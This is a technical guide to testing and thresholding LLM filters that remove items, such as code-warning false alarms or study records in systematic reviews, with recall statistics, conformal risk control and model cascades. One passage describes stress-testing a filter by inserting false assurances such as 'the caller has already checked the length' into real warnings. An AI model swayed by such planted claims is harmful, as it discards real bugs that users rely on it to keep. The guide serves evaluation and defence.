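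Other models do agree too readily. Kim, Bean and colleagues (2026) built the benchmark *FramingQA* by asking about the same text in plain and negated forms. One text, a message from someone who wants to sue a store chain, belongs in the category "courts". A model answered "yes" when asked whether this was a courts question, and "yes" again to "This is not a courts question, correct?" It also agreed both that the message was a consumer question and that it was not. A model that always agrees gets two of these four questions right. Kim and colleagues tested nine open models and found that a model could do well on individual questions and still almost never answer every version of a question correctly.

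*More or Less Wrong* (2025) reports that wording can also push a model's errors in one direction on simple comparisons of numbers, where the right answer is not in dispute.

The order of the choices can also bias the answers, mainly in typed decision models, as in the pairwise test by Lukassen and colleagues. Several of those models also chose an answer that most people supposedly preferred, which does look like accepting what they were told.

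Lukassen and colleagues took their data from a benchmark that always put the better answer first, so a model that favoured the first answer would have looked accurate. They avoided this by putting the better answer second in half of the pairs. Similarly, if a designer tests a filter with "keep" always listed first, a model that favours the first option would look cautious.

A tendency to agree could explain why models approved invalid comments and why false assurances affected their answers. It doesn't explain why models disputed false alarms, why Braun's models answered "no" so often, or why the same prompt made some models keep nearly every alert and others dismiss many of them. None of these studies asked both "Is this warning real?" and "Is this warning a false alarm?" about the same labelled warnings, so a designer who wants to know how a particular filter behaves has to run that test.

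### Testing both wordings

The designer needs a set of labelled items and two versions of the question:

- **Wording A:** "Is this warning about a real bug?" The software removes the warning if the answer is "no".
- **Wording B:** "Is this warning a false alarm?" The software removes the warning if the answer is "yes".

The designer should vary only the wording, keeping the same model, evidence and room for reasoning. For each wording, the designer measures the share of real items the model removes and the share of worthless items it keeps. These two error rates suggest how the model leans.

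| Result | Likely lean |
|---|---|
| A makes more wrong keeps, B makes more wrong removals | Towards "yes" |
| A makes more wrong removals, B makes more wrong keeps | Towards "no" |
| Both remove many real items and keep few worthless ones | Towards calling warnings false, whatever the wording |
| Both keep many worthless items and remove few real ones | Towards calling warnings real, whatever the wording |
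| Both make many errors of each kind | None, but the model can't tell the items apart |

Suppose the set contains 100 real warnings and 300 false alarms, with these results:

| | Wrong removals | Wrong keeps | Accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Wording A | 4 | 135 | 65% |
| Wording B | 15 | 60 | 81% |

This model is biased towards answering "yes". Wording B is more accurate because it makes 75 fewer wrong keeps, but it also makes 11 more wrong removals. Wording A is therefore better if a wrong removal is more than about 7 times as bad as a wrong keep. If it is more than about 41 times as bad, keeping everything is better than using either wording.

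The designer can also ask both questions and remove a warning only if both answers support removing it. In this example, that would lose at most 4 real warnings, because wording A keeps the other 96. It would leave between 135 and 195 false alarms in the queue and double the number of calls to the model.

Some differences between the wordings will be due to chance. Sending each prompt twice, as Lukassen and colleagues did, shows how often the verdict changes when the prompt doesn't. A designer who chooses the better wording after seeing the results should confirm the choice on a second set of labelled items. Liu and Gao's best prompt looked like a clear success at first, but not when they tried it on new functions. False assurances lowered Qwen-Plus's detection by only 1 percentage point on their first set, but by 11 points on a later one.

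The test should also cover the evidence that comes with the items. The designer can take warnings known to be real, add a false assurance to each, such as the comment "the caller has already checked the length", and count how many more the filter removes. If it removes noticeably more, a separate call should check such statements before the filter relies on them.

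## Measuring wrong removals before the filter is used

A filter that keeps all 20 real items in a test may still wrongly remove one in ten in use. A test is more informative when it contains more real items, but most queues contain few. Much of the evidence on wrong removals comes from medicine, where researchers have counted them for many LLMs that screen studies for systematic reviews.

A systematic review collects every study on a question, such as whether a drug prevents fractures, and usually combines their results. Reviewers search databases with broad terms, then screen the records in two stages. They first read only titles and abstracts and remove the clearly irrelevant records, then read the full text of the rest. Two people normally judge each record independently. *Compact large language models for title and abstract screening in systematic reviews* (Sciurti, Migliara and colleagues,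 2025) describes a review on an antibiotic-resistant bacterium that began with 21,116 records. The reviewers kept 322 after the first stage and 25 after the second.

An LLM that does the first stage of screening for a systematic review is a remove-only filter, and the real items are the studies that belong in the review. If it wrongly keeps a record, somebody spends a few minutes reading it, but if it wrongly removes a study, the review may reach a different result. *Single screening versus conventional double screening for study selection in systematic reviews* examined seven cases in which one person had screened the records alone, and in three of them the missed studies would have substantially changed the combined results. A common standard for screening tools is a recall of at least 95%, according to *Optimal large language models to screen citations for systematic reviews* (Oami, Okada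 and Nakada, 2025).

### Results from 2025 and 2026

Looareesuwan, Ponthongmak and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-driven study selection in systematic reviews of randomized controlled trials*, tested three models on five reviews from their own department. The table shows how many real items each model removed, with workload savings in brackets.

| Review | Records | Real items | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Llama 3.1 | Qwen 2.5 |
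|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Hernia prevention | 3,937 | 18 | 0 (97%) | 0 (97%) | 2 (99%) |
| Antivirals after kidney transplants | 3,055 | 21 | 2 (90%) | 1 (89%) | 4 (98%) |
| Fracture prevention | 572 | 44 | 0 (77%) | 0 (72%) | 8 (82%) |
| Statin doses | 2,890 | 30 | 0 (95%) | 3 (91%) | 7 (97%) |
| Cost of heart failure drugs | 365 | 68 | 0 (65%) | 1 (62%) | 12 (76%) |
| All five | 10,819 | 181 | 2 (92%) | 5 (91%) | 33 (97%) |

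Over the five reviews, recall was 99% for Gemini, 97% for Llama and 82% for Qwen. Qwen left 416 fewer irrelevant records than Gemini but removed 31 more relevant ones. It is therefore the better filter only if removing a relevant record is less than about 13 times as bad as keeping an irrelevant one, and few reviewers would accept that weighting.

Other tests gave less consistent results. Oami and colleagues ran four older models on five questions about sepsis. For the review in *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Emergency Department Overcrowding*, Wang, Qasem and colleagues (2026) checked two Llama models on 150 records they had labelled by hand. Shin, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested newer models in *Efficacy of Large Language Models for Screening of Systematic Reviews*, screening 165 records about infections around artificial joints twice, three weeks apart.

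Two other tests used different tasks. In *AI-Assisted Systematic Review*, Sung, Altahsh and Garrison (2026) repeated the searches behind 25 reviews by Cochrane, an organisation that publishes systematic reviews, and had GPT-5 Thinking rank the abstracts. The table below counts the top 15% as kept, a cut-off they chose in advance. In *Using large language models to directly screen electronic databases*, Tran, Grana Possamai and colleagues (2025) asked a language model only to recognise randomised trials, which assign patients to treatments by chance, among a month's publications on diabetes.

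| Test | Model | Records | Real items | Recall | Workload saved |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Sepsis | GPT-4o | 16,669 | 41 | 90% | about 97% |
| Sepsis | Llama 3.3 70B | 16,669 | 41 | 95% | about 93% |
| Sepsis | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 16,669 | 41 | 100% | about 85% |
| Sepsis | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 16,669 | 41 | 100% | about 80% |
| Emergency departments | Llama 3.3 70B | 150 | 80 | 67.5% | 59% |
| Emergency departments | Llama 4 Scout | 150 | 80 | 80% | 52% |
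| Joint infections (two runs) | GPT-5 | 165 | 26 | 96%, 85% | 62%, 76% |
| Joint infections (two runs) | GPT-5 Pro | 165 | 26 | 54%, 62% | 91%, 89% |
| Joint infections (two runs) | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 165 | 26 | 46%, 46% | 90%, 89% |
| 25 Cochrane reviews | GPT-5 Thinking | 144,120 | 1,123 | 72% | 85% |
| Randomised trials | GPT-4o mini | 6,377 | 210 | 100% | 83% |

The sepsis recalls here are simple counts, such as 37 out of 41 for GPT-4o. Oami and colleagues instead report a sensitivity (recall) of 0.85 and a specificity (the share of worthless records removed) of 0.97 for GPT-4o, and 0.94 and 0.85 for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Gemini missed nothing, so its sensitivity of 0.94 probably comes from a standard correction for zero counts, which adds half a kept study and half a missed one to each question. Applying this correction to the counts reproduces both the 0.94 and its confidence interval of 0.81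 to 0.98.

Newer or more expensive models were not reliably safer. GPT-5 Pro had the highest accuracy in the joint infection test, about 92%, but it removed 12 of the 26 real records in one run and 10 in the other. Shin and colleagues describe the models' accuracy as near-human, but removing all 165 records would have scored 84%. All the models in these tests are more than a year old, so current ones may do better.

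In the emergency department test, Wang and colleagues say they drew the 150 records at random, and a hand check found 53% of them relevant. At that rate, about 1,000 of all 1,888 records would be relevant, but the models and the people checking them passed only 390 on to full-text reading. Either the sample was not representative, the hand check used a looser standard than the screening, or the screening wrongly removed most of the relevant records.

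GPT-5 Thinking ranked most of the Cochrane studies near the top of its lists but some close to the bottom, so reviewers would have had to read 96% of the abstracts to find every one. More than half of the 1,123 publications were supplementary, such as study protocols, but finding only the main reports would still have meant reading 89%. Sung and colleagues conclude that people still need to read every abstract. A filter that removes items one by one might do better, because judging each abstract separately is a different task from ranking thousands of them.

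### "Include when in doubt"

Abstracts often leave out details that decide whether a study is eligible, so Looareesuwan and colleagues told the models to favour inclusion. For each of four criteria (patients, treatments, outcomes and study design), the model first noted the relevant information in the abstract and whether it matched the criterion. The model had to answer "true" if the information was unclear or missing, and could answer "false" only if the abstract explicitly contradicted the criterion. A single "false" removed the study.

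For the full texts, they reversed the rule, so that missing or unclear information made a study ineligible. Gemini had lost none of the studies in the fracture and statin reviews when it judged abstracts, but it lost 3 to 5 from each review when it judged full texts, depending on the run. The full texts were also much longer, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the rule, but the extra information did not make up for the stricter rule.

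Sciurti and colleagues changed the balance between keeping useful records and removing worthless ones without changing the prompt. They had three small models rate each record from 0 to 100 and compared different cut-offs. In a review of vitamins against COVID-19, with a cut-off of 25 or 50, the models kept 88% to 93% of the records that people had kept. At 75, they kept 74% to 92%, but every model removed over 90% of the worthless records. The best cut-off for Llama 3.1 8B was 55 in one review, 65 in another and 97 in the third, so a designer can't copy a cut-off from someone else's review.

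They also gave every invalid answer a rating of 0, which removes the record, instead of a rating of 100, which would have kept it. Invalid answers made up only 0.1% to 0.3% of the two open models' output, but in the review with 21,116 records that is roughly 20 to 60 records removed without a judgement.

The instruction "include when in doubt" helps only if the model treats a case as doubtful. When a model misreads a criterion, a suitable study can appear to clearly contradict it, so the instruction doesn't apply. Qwen had the same instructions as Gemini and Llama but still lost 18% of the real items. It often treated "any of the following" as "all of the following", and so rejected studies that met one listed condition. Gemini sometimes rejected studies of people over 40 or over 70 because the criteria required adults aged 18 and over.

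The instruction can also produce strange wrong keeps. Llama kept a hernia study in rodents because the results might be relevant to people.

If a filter removes a study for failing any one criterion, small error rates on each criterion can add up to a large loss. A safer rule is to remove a study only if it fails at least two criteria. *Successful incorporation of single reviewer assessments during systematic review screening* tested this rule with human reviewers in 24 reviews. The reviews lost an average of 8.6% of the eligible studies when a single reviewer could exclude a record for any reason, and 1.2% when the record had to fail at least two criteria. An LLM filter could use the same rule if it judges every criterion instead of stopping at the first failure, though the rule would save less work.

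### Why results differ between reviews

Some of the differences may be due to chance. The hernia review had 18 real items, so one more miss would lower recall by almost 6 percentage points. Llama lost 3 of the 30 statin studies and none of the 44 fracture studies. If it were equally likely to lose any of the 74, all three misses would fall in the statin review about 6% of the time.

Some criteria are also harder to apply than others. Randomised trials are usually labelled as such in their abstracts, which helps explain GPT-4o mini's perfect recall. The fracture and statin reviews instead looked for emulated trials, which use existing patient records to imitate a randomised trial. Llama sometimes failed to recognise these from descriptions of their statistical methods.

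How much work a filter saves depends partly on the share of records that are relevant. In the heart failure review, 19% of the records were relevant, so no filter could save more than 81% of the work without losing some of them. The limit for the hernia review was 99.5%.

The same model can behave differently in different products. According to *Leveraging prompt-driven generative AI for systematic reviews in digital psychiatry*, GPT-5's Auto mode applied the criteria so strictly that it excluded every article, while its Agent mode let in many that were only loosely related. Results can also vary between runs. GPT-5 lost one of the 26 joint infection records in the first run and four in the second.

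Recall also depends on which records count as relevant. Shin and colleagues counted the 26 that people had passed on to full-text reading, but only 15 of these ended up in the published review. Losing any of the other 11 does no harm, since the reviewers rejected them anyway. All three models removed the same one of the 26 in the first run and the same four in the second, and none of these were among the final 15. GPT-5 removed no others, so it lost no study that the published review included. Gemini 2.5 Pro removed 14 of the 26, so it must have lost at least three of the final 15.

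The studies in the finished review are therefore the better test for a filter that does only the first stage, although there are fewer of them.

### How much a test without misses proves

Suppose a filter removes a share *w* of all real items, and each real item has the same independent chance of being lost. The chance that it loses none of the *n* real items in a test is

(1 − *w*)^*n*

A filter that wrongly removes 10% of real items has a 12% chance (0.9²⁰) of passing a test on 20 real items without removing any of them.

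To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with no misses, set this chance to 5% and solve for *w*:

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

This is the one-sided 95% upper limit. If the true rate were higher, fewer than 5% of tests this size would have no misses. For more than about 20 real items, 3/*n* is a good approximation.

| Real items, none lost | Upper limit on wrong-removal rate | Example |
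|---:|---:|---|
| 18 | 15.3% | Gemini 2.0 Flash, hernia review |
| 20 | 13.9% | |
| 40 | 7.2% | |
| 41 | 7.0% | Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, sepsis |
| 68 | 4.3% | Gemini 2.0 Flash, heart failure review |
| 210 | 1.4% | GPT-4o mini, randomised trials |
| 300 | 1.0% | |

Tran and colleagues give a lower limit of 98.3% for recall in the trial test, which corresponds to an upper limit of 1.7% for the wrong-removal rate, instead of 1.4%. Their limit differs because their interval is two-sided and so uses a tail probability of 0.025 in place of 0.05.

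The formula does not include the total number of records. The hernia review had more than ten times as many records as the heart failure review, but its limit is over three times as high because it had fewer real items. Its 3,919 worthless records can be used to measure how much work Gemini saves, but not how many studies it loses.

Some common measures can look good even when a filter wrongly removes many relevant records. Sciurti and colleagues report that, at the best cut-offs, over 99% of the records each model removed were irrelevant. But in the review of the resistant bacterium, only 25 of the 21,116 records belonged in the final review, so a filter that removed everything would score 99.9%. Agreement between repeated runs has the same weakness. GPT-4o gave the same answers about 99% of the time on the sepsis questions, but 1% of the 5,634 records for the first question is 56 records,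 seven times the number of relevant ones.

A designer needs 59 real items with no misses to show a recall of at least 95%, so the perfect scores on the 41 sepsis studies are not enough. Showing a recall of at least 99% takes 299 real items with no misses. About 0.25% of the records in the sepsis searches were real, and at that rate a random sample would need about 24,000 records to include 59 real ones.

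Running two separate tests usually takes less work. A random sample of a few hundred items is enough to estimate the workload saved. To estimate recall, the designer can test the filter on known real items, such as studies in earlier reviews or bugs that a team has already fixed. Items people have already found may be easier to recognise than those they overlooked, so this test may overestimate recall.

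When a test does include misses, the upper limit on the miss rate is the rate at which that many misses or fewer would occur 5% of the time. The filter in the example queue lost 2 of 50 real items, which gives an upper limit of about 12%. Its measured recall is 96%, but its true recall could be as low as about 88%.

These limits are too optimistic if the real items resemble one another. A filter tends to keep or remove five papers about the same trial together, so they provide less evidence than five unrelated studies. The limits also hold only if the designer didn't adjust the prompt after seeing the test results. Looareesuwan and colleagues refined their prompts on five records per review and left those records out of the test. The limits apply only to queues like the one in the test. Gemini's results on heart failure drugs provide little evidence of how it would handle surgery or code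 warnings.

### Errors in the reference standard

All of these recalls treat human decisions as correct, but people miss studies too. Estimates for one person screening alone vary:

- *Paper 2*, a guide to rapid reviews, cites an average of 5% of eligible studies missed, with 3% for experienced reviewers and 6% for less experienced ones.
- *Successful incorporation of single reviewer assessments during systematic review screening* found the 8.6% mentioned above, with a 95% confidence interval of 6.0% to 12.1%.
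- Flemyng, Noel-Storr and colleagues (2025), in *Position statement on artificial intelligence (AI) use in evidence synthesis*, cite a randomised trial that found 13%.

Individual reviewers can do far worse. In *Single screening versus conventional double screening for study selection in systematic reviews*, an inexperienced reviewer missed 11 of 19 studies. An LLM with 90% recall may be about as good as one person, though the studies differ too much for an exact ranking.

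Two reviewers miss fewer studies than one, but not every reference standard comes from two experienced people. In the sepsis test, two people screened every record, but 15 of the 18 reviewers had never published a systematic review. In the fracture and statin reviews, one person made the first selection, and senior colleagues then checked it.

These errors can raise or lower measured recall, depending on whether the filter makes the same ones. Suppose a queue contains 100 eligible studies, people find 95 of them, and the filter keeps 90 of the 100, a true recall of 90%. If the filter also removed the five that people missed, researchers will count five misses among 95 and measure a recall of 94.7%, almost five points too high. If it kept those five, they will count ten misses and measure a recall of 89.5%, which is slightly too low, and they will record the five extra studies as wrong keeps.

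Human reviewers can also include a study that doesn't meet the criteria. A filter that correctly removes it then appears to have made a mistake. Shin and colleagues found that models sometimes excluded a full text for a different reason than the reviewers did, and that several models often gave the same reason. They suggest that the human screening may have been biased, but models tend to share errors, so their agreement is weak evidence that they were right.

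Disputes like these probably explain only some of the counted errors. In *Analysis of article screening and data extraction performance*, an AI platform screened 160 abstracts and kept 107 of the 119 that human reviewers had kept. The reviewers had disagreed about 22 of the abstracts, but only 2 of the platform's 12 wrong removals and 4 of its 17 wrong keeps were among those 22.

An expert who doesn't know which decisions came from the model can recheck the records on which the model and people disagreed. The expert should check both the records that only the model kept and those that only people kept. Checking only the second group, which the model may have wrongly removed, can only make the filter look better. The expert should also read a sample of the records that both removed, since rechecking disagreements can't reveal studies that both wrongly removed.

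### What Cochrane and its partners allow

In 2025, four organisations that publish reviews (Cochrane, the Campbell Collaboration, JBI and the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence) agreed on a joint position on AI, set out by Flemyng and colleagues. Authors may use AI if they can show that it won't compromise the rigour or integrity of their review. People must oversee it, and the published review must disclose any AI that made or suggested judgements, including which studies are eligible. The authors remain responsible for the result.

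The statement sets no minimum recall. It asks authors to consider the review's purpose and how much harm an error would do, and says they may need to pilot the tool on their own review if they are unsure how well it will work. Finding out is hard in a review with 20 eligible studies, because even if the pilot wrongly removed none of them, the formula would give an upper limit of 14% on the rate of wrong removals.

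Cochrane's group for rapid reviews, which take shortcuts to finish sooner, is stricter. In *Responsible Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Rapid Reviews*, Gartlehner, Nussbaumer-Streit and colleagues (2025) advise against fully automating any step. They suggest using AI to recheck the abstracts that a single human reviewer has excluded. The model can only restore studies, so its mistakes can add reading time but can't remove a study that the person kept. If the person misses 13% of the eligible studies and the model recovers 90% of those, the review loses only 1.3%. It will lose more if the model tends to miss the same studies as the person. The drawback is that a person still has to read every abstract first.

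Cochrane may eventually let AI do more. In a 2026 talk, Ella Flemyng of Cochrane gave the example of an urgent review on climate and health. An AI tool could make the screening decisions itself if it performs well enough, it flags disagreements, and people can audit every decision. Otherwise, it should only make suggestions.

Cochrane is testing two tools, Laser AI and Nested Knowledge, which it chose from 48 submissions, according to Knowledgespeak's *Cochrane selects Laser AI and Nested Knowledge for evidence synthesis platform study*. Cochrane says that choosing them is not an endorsement. The study will compare the tools with pairs of human reviewers on about 15 review updates, with performance thresholds set in advance, Knowledgespeak reports. The more eligible studies those updates contain, the more the comparison can show about wrong removals. If there are 300 and a tool misses none,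 the upper limit on its miss rate will be 1%, but an update adds only the studies published since the last version, which may be a handful.

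## Setting a removal threshold with a statistical guarantee

Testing a finished filter shows how many real items it loses. If the model scores each item, a designer can also choose an acceptable rate of wrong removals first, then look for a threshold that keeps them below that rate. Suppose a higher score means an item is more likely to be worthless, and the software removes every item that scores above the threshold. Raising the threshold then keeps more real items but saves less work.

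### Where the score comes from

The score can be the probability the model assigns to the token "remove", a confidence rating the model writes, or the share of "remove" answers across several runs of the same prompt.

Token probabilities require no extra computation, but they are often wrong. In *Cascadeability and the Realization Gap*, Hou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had small LLMs judge whether documents met a condition, such as a court opinion reversing a lower court's ruling. They compared the small models' probabilities with a larger model's verdicts on ten collections. The share of documents that met the condition was often lower than the probabilities implied.

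The harm from this error depends on the question. A filter that removes documents unlikely to meet the condition would wrongly keep more of them. If the condition is "this warning is a false alarm", the same error causes the filter to remove real warnings. The errors also varied between collections, so Hou and colleagues recommend setting a separate threshold for each collection and question.

Scores can also bunch together. *Beyond Linear LLM Invocation* (Hou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a small model that judged whether film reviews were positive. Its scores were concentrated between 0.80 and 0.85, and positive reviews did not reliably score higher than negative ones, so no threshold would work well.

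Written ratings also need a separate threshold for each collection, because the best threshold for one of Sciurti and colleagues' models varied widely between reviews.

Repeated votes are coarse, since ten answers allow only eleven different scores. They also miss any error the model makes every time.

Unlike the cost rule, a guarantee on wrong removals doesn't need accurate probabilities, because the designer can set the threshold from the scores of items known to be real. If the scores are poor, the guarantee still holds, but the filter saves less work. If the scores were random, a threshold that removed 5% of the real items would also remove only about 5% of the worthless ones.

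### Conformal risk control

*Conformal Risk Control* (2022) introduced a method for setting such a threshold. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) lists limiting the false-negative rate, which here means the wrong-removal rate, among its uses. For a remove-only filter, the steps are:

1. Collect *n* known real items that played no part in developing the prompt, and have the model score them.
2. Choose a target rate of wrong removals, *α*.
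3. For each possible threshold, count the real items that score above it. Call this number *k*.
4. Accept the threshold only if (*k* + 1) / (*n* + 1) ≤ *α*.
5. Use the lowest accepted threshold, because it removes the most items.

Suppose the designer has 100 real items and a target of 5%. The filter can wrongly remove four of them, because 5/101 is 4.95%, but not five, because 6/101 is 5.9%. If the five highest scores among the real items are 0.99, 0.98, 0.96, 0.95 and 0.93, the threshold is 0.93, and the filter removes only items that score above it.

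The extra 1 in the numerator allows for the next real item, whose score the designer doesn't know. Someone who could see all 101 real items' scores, including the new one, could choose the lowest threshold that removed at most five of them. If the new item is equally likely to have any rank among the 101, the chance that it is one of those removed is at most 5/101. The designer sees only 100 scores, so the rule allows only four of those items to be removed, which leaves room for the new item to be the fifth. This threshold is at least as high as the one chosen with all 101 scores, so the chance of removing the new item is also at most 5/101.

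With fewer than 19 real items, a 5% target allows no removals. Even if a threshold removed none of 18 real items, the result would be 1/19, or 5.3%. For a 1% target, the minimum is 99 real items.

### A guarantee on average

The 5% is an average over many repetitions of the whole procedure, including the collection of the 100 real items. A set of 100 may be unusually easy, which makes the threshold too low. If no two items have the same score, the filter's true wrong-removal rate is above 5% in about 44% of repetitions and above 9% in about 5% of them.

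The number of real items lost also varies from queue to queue. Even if the true loss rate is exactly 5%, about one in ten queues with 50 real items will lose five or more.

A designer who wants more certainty about the threshold can use a stricter method, Learn-Then-Test. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) explains that this method tests whether each threshold's error rate is too high and accounts for the number of tests. One version starts with the most cautious threshold and stops at the first one that fails. The table compares how many misses the two methods allow, using an exact binomial test for Learn-Then-Test.

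| Known real items | Misses allowed for 5% on average | Misses allowed for 95% confidence that the rate is at most 5% |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 18 | No removals possible | No removals possible |
| 19 | 0 | No removals possible |
| 59 | 2 | 0 |
| 100 | 4 | 1 |
| 300 | 14 | 8 |

Both columns count individual items, which is misleading if real items come in similar groups. The designer can instead treat each past queue as one example. The general form of the rule, which *CARE* (2026) applies to medical summaries, gives each example a loss between 0 and 1 and replaces *k* with the sum of the losses. Here, the loss is the share of a queue's real items that the filter would have removed. With 40 past queues and a 5% target, the losses can total at most 1.05, an average of about 2.6% per queue.

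### Losses that go up and down

The method also assumes that raising the threshold never increases the loss. This holds for wrong removals if each item has a fixed score. The original paper proves that without this assumption, the true loss can exceed the target by an arbitrary amount.

The share of real items in the filtered queue doesn't meet the condition, because it can rise and then fall as the threshold is lowered. The first items removed are mostly worthless, but later ones may be mostly real. Two papers from 2026, *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* and *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses*, extend the method to such measures. The method in the second requires enough labelled items relative to the number of thresholds considered.

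A removal cap can cause the same problem. If a threshold marks too many items, the software leaves the whole queue unchanged. A slightly higher threshold could bring the number of removals below the cap, so the software would carry them out and lose more real items. The designer should therefore set the threshold with the cap switched off. Switching the cap on afterwards can only keep more items.

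### Cascades of a cheap and a strong model

Database researchers have developed similar guarantees mainly to save money. A *semantic filter* selects the records that meet a condition written in ordinary language, such as "the paper claims to outperform this baseline". Asking a strong LLM about every record is expensive. In a *model cascade*, a cheap model gives each record a score, which is the probability that the record meets the condition. The software removes records with low scores, accepts those with high scores, and sends only the rest to the strong model.

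LOTUS, an open-source system described in *Semantic Operators and Their Optimization* (Patel, Jha and colleagues, 2025), works this way. Its user sets targets for recall and precision (the share of accepted records that are correct) and an acceptable chance of failure. The strong model labels a sample of at least 100 records. Records with higher scores are more likely to be sampled, and LOTUS weights the results to correct for this. It then chooses the two thresholds, using a normal approximation to allow for sampling error.

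Patel and colleagues tested the cascade on 1,000 factual claims, using Llama models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. It cut the fact-checking program's total running time from 329 to 190 seconds, while accuracy fell only from 91.2% to 91.0%. The default settings are fairly permissive, with targets of 90% and a 20% chance of failure.

### BARGAIN's stricter guarantee

*Cut Costs, Not Accuracy* (Zeighami, Shankar and Parameswaran, 2025) criticises the statistics that LOTUS takes from an earlier method, SUPG. They use a normal approximation, which is reliable only for large samples, but the point of a cascade is to label few records. In its simplest form, the approximation gives a margin of error of zero when a sample of 20 real items contains no misses, although 20 items are too few to show that misses never occur.

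To show how badly this can fail, Zeighami and colleagues relabelled 100 low-scoring records in an image dataset as real. SUPG then missed its target in more than 75% of runs, although the user had allowed it to miss in only 10%.

Their own system, BARGAIN, gives a guarantee that holds for samples of any size. The user can set a target for accuracy, precision or recall. For accuracy, BARGAIN starts with a high threshold on the cheap model's confidence and has the strong model label random records above it until it can accept or reject the threshold. It then tries a lower one. This concentrates the labels on records that help to choose the threshold.

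The test works like a series of bets that the cheap model meets the target. The stake starts at 1, grows when the strong model agrees with the cheap one and shrinks when it disagrees. If the cheap model's true accuracy is below the target, the stake has at most a 10% chance of ever reaching 10. A user who tolerates a 10% chance of failure can therefore check the stake after every label and accept the threshold once the stake reaches 10.

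The table shows results for targets of 90%, with GPT-4o mini as the cheap model and GPT-4o as the strong one. The middle two columns come from runs with an accuracy target and the last two from runs with a recall target.

| Collection | Base rate | Strong-model calls avoided, SUPG | Strong-model calls avoided, BARGAIN | Real share after filtering, SUPG | Real share after filtering, BARGAIN |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
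| Game reviews | 23% | 3% | 37% | 34% | 40% |
| Court opinions | 59% | 24% | 59% | 78% | 82% |
| Film scripts | 22% | 2% | 11% | 28% | 33% |
| Wikipedia discussions | 25% | 4% | 43% | 46% | 51% |

The recall results matter most for a remove-only filter, and they show modest gains. On the game reviews, a real share of 40% means that BARGAIN removed roughly 42% to 48% of the queue. It also used 400 labels from the strong model to choose the threshold for a collection of only 855 reviews. A much larger collection would spread that labeling work over more items.

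### Rare real items

Recall is hard to guarantee when real items are rare. In one of BARGAIN's test collections, 2% of the records were real items, so a random sample of 400 records would contain about eight. Showing 90% recall with 90% confidence takes a sample with at least 22 real items, even if the filter removes none of them.

Zeighami and colleagues prove more generally that if a method samples high-scoring records more often and guarantees its recall target on every possible dataset, its output must be mostly worthless records when real ones are rare. For example, on three collections with base rates of 0.1% to 2%, filtering with BARGAIN's strict version barely raised the share of real records.

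BARGAIN therefore offers a weaker guarantee, which covers only the real items in score ranges where at least a chosen share of records is real. With that share set at 2%, the proportion of kept records that were real rose to between 22% and 98% on the same three collections, and BARGAIN still met its recall target. When the share was set at 5% or more, it began to miss the target on one collection.

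The weaker guarantee doesn't cover real items that the cheap model labels worthless with high confidence. The Android audio driver bug could be one of these, since a plausible but false argument makes it look harmless. A designer who expects such items should find known examples and check how the model scores them before relying on the weaker guarantee.

### Recall measured against another model

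In LOTUS and BARGAIN, an item counts as real if the strong model labels it real. Many papers on semantic filters use this convention, including *Towards Online Adaptive LLM-based Semantic Filtering* (2026). It suits someone who would otherwise run the strong model on every item, but the guarantee doesn't cover the strong model's hallucinations.

Suppose a queue contains 100 real items, and the strong model recognises 90 of them. A cascade with 95% recall relative to that model keeps about 86 of the 90 if its losses are spread evenly across the items the model accepts. It may also keep a few of the other 10 by luck. In the fact-checking test, the cascade reached 99.8% of the accuracy of the program that used only the strong model, but that program was wrong on 8.8% of the claims.

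Strong models can also give very different answers. Hou and colleagues used two of them to identify which of 489 contracts contained a promise not to sue or not to challenge intellectual property rights. Gemma 4 12B flagged 47% of the contracts and Qwen 3.6 27B flagged 19%. Their answers therefore differed on at least 28% of the contracts, so at least one model was wrong on 14% or more. A cascade could meet a 95% accuracy target measured against either model's answers and still be wrong about many of the contracts.

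The designer can get a guarantee about truly real items by applying the conformal rule to human-labelled items, scored by the same model that the filter will use. If a strong model makes some of the final decisions, its wrong removals also count towards *k*. If it wrongly removes 10% of the real items sent to it, changing the cheap model's thresholds may not be enough to bring the overall loss down to 5%. The strong model then needs its own removal threshold.

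### Newer methods

Hou and colleagues compared LOTUS and BARGAIN with two other systems on ten collections containing about 254,000 records in total. ScaleDoc trains a small neural network for each question. Task Cascade has an LLM devise simpler questions for the cheap model to answer first. The target was 95% accuracy, with a 5% chance of failure. These are the results with Qwen models:

| System | Runs that met the target | Strong-model calls avoided |
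|---|---:|---:|
| LOTUS | 98.2% | 83% |
| BARGAIN | 98.8% | 49% |
| ScaleDoc | 85.0% | 51% |
| Task Cascade | 8 of 10 | 79% |

LOTUS did much better than BARGAIN's criticism might suggest, although it missed the target in 13 of 100 runs on the contracts. The test was fairly easy for the normal approximation, because the strong model labelled 10% of each collection. The adapted version of BARGAIN may have done worse because it had to use thresholds symmetric around 0.5, such as 0.1 and 0.9.

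Avoiding calls to the strong model doesn't always save money. Task Cascade cost 3 to 12 times as much as running the strong model on every record, mostly because it was expensive to set up.

An accuracy target is also a poor choice for most removal filters, because a filter can meet it by removing everything if real items are rare. When Hou and colleagues reduced the share of matching records to 10% in two collections, the systems' F1 scores differed by more than 20 percentage points, though the accuracy of LOTUS and BARGAIN hardly changed.

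In *Beyond Linear LLM Invocation* (2026), Hou and colleagues try to reduce the number of LLM calls by grouping similar records and having an LLM judge a sample from each group. If the sample is sufficiently one-sided, the rest of the group gets the majority label. Otherwise, the method splits the group again. They report 1.28 to 355 times fewer LLM calls than earlier systems, with comparable accuracy. In a remove-only filter, this method could remove a rare real item from a group of similar-looking false alarms without any LLM reading it.

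In *Fast LLM-Based Semantic Filtering*, Kim, Catheland and Ailamaki (2026) start with the same grouping method and train a lightweight model only if the groups are too mixed. They also add a safety margin only where there are few labelled records. On three collections of 10,000 documents, their method was 1.6 to 2 times as fast as the best earlier method and met a 90% accuracy target on 95% of the questions.

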